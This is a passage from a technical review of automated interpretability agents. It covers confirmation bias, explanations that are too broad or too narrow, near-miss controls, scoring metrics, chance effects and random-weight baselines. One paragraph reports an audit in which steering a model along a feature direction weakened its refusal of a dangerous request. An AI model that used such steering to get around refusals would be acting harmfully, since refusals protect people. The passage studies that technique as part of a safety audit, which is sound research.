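- Dual-Goal asks the model to work out two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers exactly the triples that DAX excludes. The feedback is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

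These instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the headline result, which matches the averages for the six set-ups with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal, perhaps because keeping track of two complementary rules is too much for a model that has to answer immediately. For a vase agent, Think-in-Opposites would mean something like keeping the vase and the room the same but swapping the roses for a plant that isn't red or isn't a flower, which is close to a near-miss control.

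Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models to behave as they had under these instructions, so that the instructions would no longer be necessary. The fine-tuned models showed less confirmation bias on another discovery task, the Blicket test, and succeeded at it more often. They also got better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics.

As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, later work on Wason's experiment showed that running positive tests is not always a bias. If the hidden rule is narrower than the current guess, a triple that fits the guess can prove it wrong. The paper uses Wason's ratio anyway because its hidden rules are generally broad. The proof above has the same asymmetry, which limits how far the result carries over. For example, if an agent's hypothesis is "negative contractions" but the feature responds only to "can't", positive tests can prove the hypothesis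 wrong.

The experiment also differs from interpretability work in that an agent studying a neuron sees graded scores, starts with ten or more examples instead of one, and is often told to include controls. The strongest model that Jhaveri and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind current models and already had one of the highest ratios. Newer agents may well do better without special instructions. Still, there is some direct evidence that interpretability agents have this problem, since people had to steer MAIA away from confirming its own guesses.

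### How explanations become too broad

Exemplars include only inputs the feature responded to, so they can't show that an explanation is too broad, though an exemplar that falls outside the explanation does show that it is too narrow. For example, ten passages containing "can't" also fit the explanations "negative contractions" and "English text". A language model that has to summarise them in a short phrase will often choose a familiar category, which may be broader than the set of inputs the feature responds to.

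Neuronpedia's "n't" label, which SAGE narrowed to "can't", probably arose this way. SAGE's trials of "won't" and "don't" were positive tests of the Neuronpedia label. Such tests can show that a label is too broad, and one clear failure is enough to refute a claim about all negative contractions. The replacement label still allows for "occasional spillover". Showing that only "can't" works takes much more testing than refuting the original label, because every other contraction is a possible exception.

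Han and colleagues give three more examples, and each of them also replaces a topic with something closer to particular words or code:

| Neuronpedia's label (shortened) | SAGE's explanation (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Land-based habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets | The word "terrestrial" and fragments of it |
| Java exceptions, especially invalid-argument errors | The string "IllegalArgument" |
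| Multithreading synchronisation and thread safety | Locking constructs in code, but not "lock" in ordinary English |

Han and colleagues conclude that repeated testing turns broad, rough explanations into precise ones. The individual cases are convincing, but they chose them as illustrations. Most of SAGE's tests can only show that an explanation is too broad, so an agent like this is unlikely to have often reported that one was too narrow.

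Marin-Llobet and Ferrando draw a similar conclusion about InterpAgent, whose tests are more balanced. For every hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. In one case the original label omitted that the feature responds only to Spanish, and InterpAgent narrowed it to Spanish verb forms expressing desire. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that revision "primarily corrects missing constraints and over-broad labels". Their evidence is that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. This evidence is weak, because an agent can broaden a label just as quickly, for example by deleting the word "red". Counting how many labels became narrower and how many became broader would settle the question.

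Parkhamchuk and Payne did count failures, although not in quite this way. They took the first 50 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-2B and compared Delphi's explanation of each with one written by a person. They judged that 19 of the 50 explanations, or 38%, failed for one of four reasons:

| Reason for failure | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, but the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
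| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

Seven of the 50 explanations (14%) were too broad or too narrow, so the 38% figure mostly reflects other problems. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't separate the two errors. They blame both on relying on the strongest activations without checking weaker ones, inputs that don't activate the feature, or inputs designed to make the explanation fail.

The categories also overlap. One of the two factually wrong explanations described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when it responds to tokens ending in "u". One could equally call that explanation far too broad.

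### An early count of both errors

In 2023, Huang and colleagues measured both errors in 300 of the neuron explanations that OpenAI's 2023 project had generated for GPT-2 XL. All 300 scored at least 0.8 on the project's scale. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had explanations that scored that high.

Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations were too broad by asking GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, putting them into sentences and checking whether the neuron activated. To test whether explanations were too specific, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the explanation. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the inputs that an explanation covered did not activate the neuron, and the explanation did not cover about half of the inputs that did.

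The same explanation was often both too broad and too specific. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". The neuron activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, whose explanation was four-digit years, activated on "1959" but not on "2003".

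These explanations could score highly and still do badly because the original scoring method used only ten texts for each neuron, five containing its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of the explanation "years 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that activates only on "2000". The mistake will show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the explanation can get a perfect score with a precision of only 0.50. Across the 300 explanations, the original score had almost no relationship with F1 (a correlation of −0.1), although all the original scores were near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation less likely.

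Recall was lower than precision, which suggests that being too specific was a bigger problem than being too broad for the explanations of these neurons. But the cutoff of zero counted even faint activations, and GPT-4 had written the explanations from the neurons' strongest activations. A higher cutoff would probably have raised recall and lowered precision, and might have made recall the higher of the two.

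### Which error to expect

In the published examples, one-shot labels for SAE features are more often too broad, while agents seem more prone to being too specific. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their own agent with Delphi on the same features. They report that the agent's wrong explanations tended to be overly specific, while Delphi's had a "vaguely-correct broadness". This is an impression from reading the explanations side by side, but it fits how the two methods work. Delphi writes one description to fit a set of passages and gets no penalty for inputs it never sees. An agent writes specific hypotheses because they are easy to test (SAGE's instructions require them), and if most of its tests are positive, those hypotheses survive.

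Whether an explanation is too specific or too broad depends at least as much on the unit as on the method. Language models describe things with ready-made phrases, and the set of inputs that a unit responds to can be smaller or larger than what the nearest phrase covers. A feature that responds to one exact word, such as "terrestrial", tends to get a label about the word's meaning, which is too broad. When a feature responds to several ways of saying the same thing, such as "so far" and "to date", the label tends to mention only the most common one, which is too specific. Both labels came from one-shot methods applied to SAE features, so knowing the method isn't enough to predict the error.

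First explanations of image detectors that rely on an attribute are likely to be too specific. Photographs are full of incidental detail, the agent sees only 15 of them, and it is looking for a particular attribute. If the detector depends on something general, such as any plant in the vase, the exemplars will still show particular plants in particular rooms. This expectation is based mostly on what the agent is shown, because none of the counts above covers image detectors.

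An agent can use the form of its explanation to decide which tests to run first. "Negative contractions" is a whole category, so the agent should try unusual members, such as "shan't". "Vases with red roses" contains details that might be incidental, so the agent should change the colour, then the kind of flower, then replace the flowers with another plant, and see whether the score stays high.

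## Choosing tests and scoring the explanation

An agent tests an explanation by predicting how the unit will respond to new inputs and then checking. The kind of test determines which mistakes it can find:

| Test | Example | What a failed prediction means |
|---|---|---|
| New input that fits the explanation | For "vases with red roses", another vase of red roses | Low score: the explanation is too broad |
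| Near-miss control | A vase of yellow roses | High score: the explanation is too specific |
| Edit of one property | The same photograph with tulips in place of the roses | No change: the score doesn't depend on roses in that picture |
| Intervention inside the model | Suppressing or amplifying a neuron | No change in the output: the neuron lacks the claimed effect |

### Inputs just outside the explanation

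To find out whether an explanation is too specific, the agent needs to test inputs that the explanation excludes. The best are near-miss controls, which differ from a predicted positive in one respect. If the explanation is "vases with red roses", a vase of yellow roses is a near miss.

Near misses sometimes have to closely resemble the inputs that activate a feature. Han and colleagues list a feature in Qwen3-4b that, according to SAGE, responds to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not to "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". "Amsterdam" and "hamster" contain the letters "mst", as do all three words that activate the feature, so they rule out the simplest explanation, that the feature detects those letters. These two words are near misses for SAGE's explanation but positive tests of the simpler one. The same input can therefore show that an explanation is too narrow or too broad,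 depending on which explanation the agent is testing.

Most of SAGE's tests are positive, but it reviews the evidence for gaps before the final explanation. During this review it can request negative controls, and it is limited to two or three extra tests per hypothesis. InterpAgent routinely writes one control for each predicted positive.

SAIA's controls are looser. Li and colleagues have a separate language model write ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the first ten include the attribute. Everything else is supposed to vary, so that the result doesn't depend on one room or camera angle. As a result, a picture meant to score low can differ from one meant to score high in many ways. For example, the easiest way to draw a vase without red roses is to leave it empty.

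When an explanation names two attributes, the controls are closer to the pictures predicted to score high. For "wooden benches on beaches", some of the pictures predicted to score low have only one of the two attributes, such as a wooden bench in a park. A high score for the park bench would show that the beach isn't necessary.

The agent also has to draw the right conclusion when a near miss activates the feature. In the table of repairs that Liu and colleagues give DAFI, this result means that the hypothesis "also covers adjacent negative contexts" and needs explicit exclusions. That seems backwards. Near misses are chosen to fall outside the hypothesis, so if they activate the feature, the hypothesis covers too little. If the hypothesis is "red roses" and yellow roses score high, changing it to "red roses, but not yellow ones" doesn't help. The repair makes sense only if the hypothesis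 was worded so loosely that it included the supposed near miss.

### Changing one property

Two separately generated pictures of vases will differ in the table, the light and the shape of the vase as well as in the flowers. Editing the flowers in one picture avoids most of the other differences. If $f(x)$ is the original picture's score and $f(x')$ is the edited picture's score, the influence of anything the two pictures share largely cancels out in $f(x') - f(x)$.

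An agent can test an explanation by removing the property it names from a high-scoring picture, or by adding that property to a low-scoring one. If the score stays high after the removal, the property wasn't necessary for that picture's high score. The explanation is then too specific, or it names something that tends to occur alongside the real cause. If the score stays low after the addition, the property alone isn't enough for a high score, and the explanation is too broad.

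A single edit shows what matters in only one picture. Suppose a detector prefers benches that are either wooden or on a beach, like one that Li and colleagues built. Turning a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one leaves the score high, although the material matters everywhere except on beaches. The agent should therefore repeat an edit on several pictures. It should also make some edits that ought to have no effect, such as recolouring the wall behind the bench, because image editors leave traces and a detector might respond to them.

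Text is easier to edit cleanly, since changing one word leaves the others as they were. In DAFI's work on a feature in Gemma-2-2B, for example, the agent first fed the model every ordinary token in its vocabulary, 255,994 of them, one at a time and without context. None activated the feature. The agent then put "Despite" in front of each token and ran them all again. This time 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". The tokens were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the added word. The agent still had to work out what the 39 tokens have in common.

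### Interventions inside the model

The tests so far concern what activates a unit. A claim about what the unit does to the model's output needs a different kind of test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* makes the distinction precise by splitting the network at the unit:

$$f(x) = g\big(a(x),\, r(x)\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, $r(x)$ is the activity of the other units in the same layer, and $g$ is the rest of the network. An explanation of the unit's inputs describes how $a(x)$ depends on $x$, while an explanation of its effect describes how $g(z, r(x))$ changes when another value, $z$, replaces the activation.

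The three common interventions differ in their choice of $z$:

- Ablation sets it to zero or to the unit's average. If the model still does the task, it didn't need the unit, or other parts made up for the loss.
- Activation patching uses the value that the unit had on a different input. This tests which information the unit passes on.
- Steering makes the value unusually high or low and looks for changes in what the model writes.

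None of these can show that a description of the unit's inputs is too broad or too specific. Steering can also push a unit far outside its normal range, where it may have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

Interventions need controls too. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a safety audit in which InterpAgent looked for features related to explosives. It then steered the model with a factor of −50 along the direction it had found, which weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request. That result alone could have been due to general damage to the model. But under the same intervention the model still answered harmless questions and refused an unrelated illegal request, which makes general damage less likely. The example covers only a handful of prompts. InterpAgent's steering test is optional, and by default it doesn't affect how the agent ranks its hypotheses.

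DAFI always intervenes, and it scores its description of the effect. It amplifies the feature in texts that already activate it and records how the logit of each possible next token changes. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability.) DAFI keeps up to 30 tokens with the largest increases, $T^+$, and up to 30 with the largest decreases, $T^-$. A language model then judges which tokens fit the description. With $\Delta_v$ for the change in token $v$, and $m_v$ equal to 1 if the token fits and 0 otherwise, the score is

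$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} m_v \Delta_v \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} m_v |\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}$$

Suppose amplifying a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2 and "wild" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" also covers the two suppressed words, so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33. The description "cute" scores 0.50, which is DAFI's pass mark.

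An earlier version of the score counted only promoted tokens, and Liu and colleagues found it easy to game because a vague description could cover all of them. The subtraction penalises descriptions that are too broad. The score still depends on the judge. When Liu and colleagues had a second language model repeat the judgments, 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions matched.

### Turning test results into a score

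When an explanation describes which inputs activate a unit, most agents' scores for it depend on two numbers. Let $p$ be the share of inputs predicted to get a high response that do get one, and let $q$ be the share of inputs predicted to get a low response that get a high one instead. A perfect explanation has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

Li and colleagues score SAIA's explanations on 10 predicted-high and 10 predicted-low images. They use a cutoff to label each actual response $y_i$ as high or low and compare it with the prediction $\hat{y}_i$. The predictiveness score is the share of matches:

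$$\text{Predictiveness} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i] = \frac{p + (1-q)}{2}$$

The second form follows because the two sets are the same size. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

DAFI uses the same two quantities, under the names activation coverage ($p$) and boundary rejection ($1-q$), but combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2\,p\,(1-q)}{p + (1-q)}$$

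A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. DAFI also requires each part to reach at least 0.8 before it accepts an explanation.

SAGE's generative accuracy uses only $p$. A language model reads the explanation and writes $N$ sentences that should activate the feature. A sentence $s_i$ counts as a success if its highest activation is more than half of $A_{\max}$, the highest activation among the feature's ten exemplars:

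$$\text{Generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\max f(s_i) > \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\max}\big]$$

The three scores can disagree about the same explanation. The following table assumes that they all use the same cutoff:

| Situation | $p$ | $q$ | Predictiveness (SAIA) | Harmonic mean (DAFI) | Generative accuracy (SAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
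| Too specific | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Unit responds to everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Generative accuracy uses only positive tests, so an explanation that is too specific can still get a perfect score. For the feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the explanation "so far" could score 1.00. Because the cutoff is high, adding "to date" can lower the score if that phrase activates the feature at only 40% of the maximum, even though it makes the explanation more complete.

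Han and colleagues partly make up for this with a second measure, predictive accuracy. A language model uses the explanation to predict the activation of every token in passages that SAGE hasn't seen, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The passages include strong, medium and weak activations, so an explanation that omits some of the inputs that activate the feature should score lower. SAGE's advantage over Neuronpedia's labels is much larger on generative accuracy than on this measure. When Liu and colleagues scored SAGE's explanations by their own method, activation coverage was 84.6% and boundary rejection was 72.8%, so near misses activated the features more often than predicted positives failed to. This fits the expectation that mostly positive testing leaves explanations too specific.

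The value of $q$ depends heavily on the choice of controls, so two agents' scores are comparable only if both are computed on the same test inputs, or at least on inputs from the same test writer.

### InterpAgent's seven measures

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando avoid relying on a single number. InterpAgent runs each hypothesis's 12 predicted positives and 12 matched controls through the model and computes seven measures:

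| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a language model can pick out the activating prompts using only the hypothesis |
| Fuzzing F1 | How often a language model accepts randomly highlighted words as the cause of the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the activating prompts fit the hypothesis than the controls do, in a language model's rating |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using vectors that represent the meaning of the texts |
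| p-value | Whether the difference in activation between the two groups could easily be chance |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference, in standard deviations |
| Judge's rating | A language model's mark out of 10 for how well the hypothesis fits the strongest examples |

The agent ranks the competing hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks. This avoids having to weigh a p-value against a score out of 10, but the ranks show only how the hypotheses compare with each other, so a poor hypothesis can come first if the others are worse.

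Some of the measures also favor hypotheses that are too broad. The judge sees only examples that activate the feature, so its rating can't reveal that a hypothesis also covers text that doesn't. Fuzzing highlights one or two random words in an activating text, asks whether they fit the hypothesis, and counts a "yes" as a success. If the hypothesis is "the ending of *can't*", the correct answer will nearly always be "no", because random words are rarely that ending. A vaguer hypothesis such as "informal English" gets more yeses.

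The p-value and Cohen's d are useful only if the agent groups the prompts by whether the hypothesis predicted that the feature would fire. The formal definitions group them by whether the feature did fire, which would produce a large difference for any hypothesis. The description of the method, however, suggests that the agent groups them by prediction.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use weak scores as hints for revising a hypothesis, and they take a poor detection score to mean that the hypothesis is too broad. But the detection score is an F1 score, which falls both when the hypothesis wrongly accepts controls and when it misses activating prompts. The agent would have to look at precision and recall separately to know whether to narrow the hypothesis or widen it.

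### How much a score changes by chance

Twenty images are few. Suppose an explanation would correctly predict 80% of all the images that the test writer might produce. If the 20 images are independent, the standard error of the predictiveness score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

So the same explanation, tested repeatedly on new sets of 20 images, would score from 0.65 to 0.95 in about 96% of the tests.

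A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 between two rounds means two more correct images. The standard error of the difference between the rounds is about 0.13, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that the new explanation is better. Each round would need about 100 images for a gain of 0.10 to be twice its standard error. The images are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since one language model wrote all the prompts and one generator made all the images.

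Keeping the highest-scoring explanation from several rounds makes the problem worse. If an agent runs four rounds and the true rate stays at 0.80, the highest of its four scores will average about 0.89. Scoring the chosen explanation on a fresh set of images would remove this bias.

Averages over many models are much more reliable. Li and colleagues average their scores over 130 models with planted dependences, which reduces the standard error from this source to about 0.008. A steady rise in that average can therefore be real even if no single run has enough images to show it.

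DAFI's tests seem to be smaller still. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, but their results are consistent with five of each kind. Five prompts can only give rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, which would explain why pass marks of 0.7 and 0.8 give exactly the same results. An explanation with a true activation coverage of 0.7 would then pass that part about 53% of the time, by getting at least four of the five prompts right.

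An agent also needs to test many near misses. If ten out of ten leave the unit inactive, as many as 26% of near misses could still activate it, because at that rate ten inactive results in a row would occur about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

An agent can use fewer images by testing the old and new explanations on the same set, choosing images for which the two make different predictions. For example, twenty pictures of vases with other flowers would distinguish "vases with red roses" from "vases with flowers" better than two ordinary rounds of testing.

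### Checking the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 scoring metrics by damaging a correct explanation. The explanation is a set of labels that mark which inputs in a dataset contain the concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of these labels, which makes the explanation too specific. The extra-labels test adds wrong labels at random until there are twice as many as in the original, which makes it too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both tests. To pass, the score has to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units, both on real networks and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

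| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Fail the missing-labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Fail the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |

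Pearson correlation passes with uniform sampling but fails with top-and-random sampling, the mix of strongest activations and random texts that OpenAI's 2023 project used. The choice of test inputs can therefore make a good metric fail.

Most failures come from units that rarely respond. Inverse balanced accuracy is the average of $p$ and $1-q$, the same formula as SAIA's predictiveness score. If a unit responds to one input in 1,000 and half the labels are deleted, every remaining label is correct, so $p$ is still 1. The unit responds to only about one in 2,000 of the unlabelled inputs, so $q$ is 0.0005 and the score falls from 1 to 0.99975. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. DAFI's harmonic mean isn't among the 18 metrics, but it would also be 0.99975 here.

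SAIA's and DAFI's scores can still be useful, because neither agent draws its controls at random from a huge dataset. SAIA's controls all show the right object, and DAFI's are close in meaning to the positives, so $q$ can be large when an explanation is too specific. But if the controls were random or very different from the positives, the scores would hardly penalise an explanation for leaving out half of the inputs that matter.

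During an investigation, SAIA checks its own conclusions by comparing the mean score of the predicted-high images with that of the predicted-low images. This difference in mean activation also fails the missing-labels test.

A metric that fails the missing-labels test can still be good at choosing between unrelated explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also measures how well each metric separates right from wrong explanations for neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0. Pearson correlation scored 0.88, while F1 and inverse balanced accuracy both scored 0.81, even though inverse balanced accuracy had failed the missing-labels test. Most of the wrong explanations in this comparison were unrelated to the right one, like "bus" for a dog neuron. It is harder for an agent to choose between similar explanations,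 as when it has found that its detector responds to flowers and needs to determine which ones.

One remedy, used by Huang and colleagues, is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing data, which may include inputs that the unit responds to but nobody thought to generate. An agent that scores its explanation only on inputs written from that explanation cannot estimate recall.

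### When the tools produce the wrong inputs

All of these scores are reliable only if the test inputs contain what the agent asked for. SAIA labels each image by its prompt, so the label is wrong if the image generator doesn't follow the prompt. When Li and colleagues blanked half of SAIA's image prompts, the agent missed the problem in one in five trials.

An unnoticed failure in image generation can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose half of the prompts in both test sets produce unrelated pictures. A vase detector gives these pictures low scores, so five of the ten predicted-high images fail. The predicted-low images all still pass, though half of them no longer test anything. The explanation scores 0.75, the same as one that is much too broad.

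A generator that shares the subject model's bias can also make a correct explanation score badly. In the most extreme setting of their experiment, Li and colleagues changed every "a person" in the prompts to "a man". If the subject model is the tie detector that scores ties higher on men, and the predicted-low prompts all ask for a person wearing a tie, all ten pictures show men and score high. The correct explanation then gets 0.5, no better than guessing. This may be part of why SAIA needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. The agent can avoid the problem by writing "a woman" in the prompt, but only if it already suspects that gender matters.

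The same bias can also keep tests from exposing a wrong explanation. If the generator puts men in offices and women in gardens, "ties in offices" will pass every test on the tie detector. More images from this generator would make the wrong explanation look more certain.

Labeling pictures by what they show helps, and SAIA could use its image-description tool to discard or relabel bad ones before computing the score. Real photographs are a stronger check because they don't depend on the generator, and Li and colleagues used them to confirm five of SAIA's findings on ordinary models. Text agents have a milder version of the problem. The exact words of a test sentence are known, but the language model may fail to write a sentence that fits the explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that this happens more with features that are abstract or depend on context.

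### Running the method on a random network

An explanation can do well on all of these tests and still reveal nothing that the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that AI interpretability has the same problem. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

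The salmon result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and an agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a unit's responses are pure noise, high or low with equal probability. A given hypothesis has about a 2% chance of correctly predicting the unit's response to at least 15 of 20 images. If an agent tries 30 hypotheses, each on its own 20 images, there is a 47% chance that at least one will do this well. Testing the best hypothesis on new images would usually show that it predicts no better than chance.

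*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because several different explanations can fit the same record of a network's activity. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical and causal claim. One useful check is to run the whole method on a network of the same design with random weights and see whether it finds an equally good explanation there.

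Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic explanations scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. They conclude that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found features the model learned or uses, and they recommend using random baselines routinely.

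Explanations of a model with random weights can be correct. Different words enter the network as different vectors, and random weights scramble these vectors without making them identical. A feature of such a network could therefore respond reliably to the word "terrestrial", and "the word *terrestrial*" would be a correct explanation by any of the scores above, though it wouldn't be evidence of anything the network had learned.

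Li and colleagues, Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues don't report running their agents on a random network. For SAIA, the check would mean randomising the weights of a detector such as YOLOv8 and asking SAIA what the detector's pedestrian score depends on. SAIA would probably report a bias, because it is instructed to find one. If it reported crosswalks again, with a similar predictiveness score, the original finding would reflect the agent and its test images more than YOLOv8. If it reported something simple, like dark pictures, or if the score stayed near 0.5, the crosswalk finding would be more credible.

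## Revising the explanation and deciding when to stop

The agent has to decide what to change when a test goes against its explanation and, if the tests support the explanation, whether they are enough to end the investigation. SAIA makes both decisions in a loop that Li and colleagues call self-reflection.

### SAIA's loop

A round goes as follows:

1. The agent tests its hypotheses until it is confident in one of them, and states that one as its conclusion.
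2. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes 10 prompts for images that should score high and 10 for images that should score low.
3. An image generator draws the 20 images, and the subject model scores them.
4. SAIA compares the mean scores of the two groups. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the run ends and the conclusion becomes the final explanation.
5. Otherwise the agent gets a set of 30 images to study: the 20 new ones and 10 real photographs with the highest scores. Each comes with its score and a label of high, moderate or low.
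6. The agent looks for what the high-scoring images have in common, writes a fresh list of hypotheses and starts another round.

The model that writes the test prompts receives only the conclusion, not the pictures the agent based it on, so those pictures can't bias it towards requesting similar ones. The instructions in step 5 attribute the conclusion to "a fellow scientist", presumably so that the agent will criticise it more freely.

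The instructions also tell the agent to put all the high-scoring images in one group, whichever set they came from. Suppose the agent had concluded "vases with red roses", but some vases of tulips and ferns in the predicted-low set scored high. Once these are grouped with the roses, the agent can see that every picture in the group contains a plant. If half the roses had scored low instead, the agent could look for what the other half had in common. The real photographs are a check on the image generator, because a property that appears only in the generated pictures may be an artifact of the generator.

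Li and colleagues stop SAIA after at most 10 rounds. If no conclusion has passed by then, SAIA returns the one that best matched the scores, typically the most recent. Most runs need only 2 to 4 rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, so a ten-round run lasts about one and a half to three and a half hours. It costs about $3.

### Revisions that narrow and revisions that broaden

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores to bears in "educational settings". On the new images, the highest scores went to images of a child interacting directly with the bear, not to educational settings in general. SAIA based its next hypotheses on this interaction.

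The first conclusion was a natural mistake, since pictures of teddy bears in classrooms usually include children. Li and colleagues' test models include a teddy bear detector with a planted bias toward young people. If the example used that detector, the revision replaced a place where children are found with the children themselves. The revised explanation's mention of "interaction" might still be unnecessary.

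This revision is closer to a replacement than to the narrowing that Li and colleagues describe. The new explanation no longer covers a bear on an empty classroom shelf, and it now covers a child hugging a bear in bed.

Clear cases of an agent simply broadening its explanation are hard to find in the published accounts of these systems. The closest is the French feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe, where InterpAgent started from an existing label. That revision also removed some inputs and added others:

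| | Teddy bear detector (SAIA) | French feature (InterpAgent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Bears in educational settings | Expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting |
| After | A child interacting with the bear | Informal French about technology and troubleshooting |
| Example no longer covered | A bear on a shelf in an empty classroom | "I know how to fix this router" |
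| Example newly covered | A child hugging a bear in bed | A French complaint about a slow computer |

In another case, an agent had grounds to broaden its explanation, but its scores did not reflect this. Liu and colleagues used DAFI to probe a feature of Gemma-2-2B with every ordinary token in the vocabulary, and 22 tokens activated it. The strongest activations were for "InThe" (40.25) and "inthe" (29.00), followed by Italian words for "in the", such as "Nei" (21.75) and "Nella" (17.75). Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated the feature. DAFI's most specific hypothesis was that the feature responds to Italian words like "Nei" and "Nella", and this hypothesis scored perfectly on both predicted positives and near misses.

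That hypothesis excludes the token with the strongest activation. It could get a perfect score only because the near misses didn't include "InThe" or the forms from other languages. DAFI's own probing had already produced the evidence for a broader explanation, but DAFI scores a hypothesis on newly written prompts.

The agents' rules may partly explain why they rarely broaden a hypothesis. Li and colleagues say SAIA revises a conclusion by narrowing or replacing it, although its instructions are more open, since they ask for hypotheses that also explain unintended high scores. DAFI narrows a hypothesis when predicted positives don't activate the feature, and it adds exclusions even when near misses do, so neither repair broadens the hypothesis.

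### Which result calls for which change

Before changing anything, the agent should check that the test inputs contain what it asked for. If they do, the pattern of successes and failures indicates what kind of revision to make:

| Test result | Revision |
|---|---|
| Predicted positives respond, and so do some near misses | Widen the explanation to what the responding inputs share |
| Some predicted positives stay low, and near misses stay low too | Narrow it to what the responding positives share |
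| Some predicted positives stay low, and some near misses respond | Replace the property with one that separates high from low |
| Two kinds of input respond, but inputs between them don't | Split it into two explanations |
| Adding or removing the property makes no difference in several inputs | Abandon it |

The same evidence can lead an agent to widen an explanation or to split it. Suppose the explanation is "vases with roses" and a vase of ferns also scores high. The detector may respond to any plant, or to roses and ferns for separate reasons. The agent can find out by testing inputs that only the broader explanation covers, such as tulips, ivy and a cactus. If these score high, it should widen the explanation to plants. If they all score low, it should report roses and ferns separately.

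An agent that skips this test can mistake one general meaning for several specific ones. Han and colleagues write that SAGE discovers that a feature has several meanings when it accepts explanations for it that don't overlap. If a feature responds to plants in general, SAGE could accept both "roses" and "ferns", which don't overlap, and describe the feature as having two meanings.

The agent should also widen an explanation in small steps. A high score for tulips supports "vases with flowers" but not "vases with anything in them". After each step, the agent needs new near misses, because the old ones may now be predicted positives.

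Narrowing an explanation carries a different risk because the agent can always add another detail. InterpAgent kept adding details when it worked on the feature with two apparent meanings, code and medical research. Its first refinement was about terms from pharmacology and geometry, especially compound or hyphenated words. The second added Spanish word forms in complex noun phrases, and the third and fourth added agreement between nouns and adjectives. Over the four rounds, the difference in activation between predicted positives and controls (Cohen's d) fell from 8.54 to 1.22, 0.86 and 0.55. The agent should have gone back to the first refinement and tried removing details from it.

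### How the other agents treat a failed test

SAGE tests each of its hypotheses separately and makes one of four decisions after each test:

| Decision | Result that leads to it | What SAGE does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The test text activates the feature strongly, as predicted | Keeps the hypothesis for the final explanation |
| Reject | Repeated tests fail or contradict the prediction | Drops the hypothesis |
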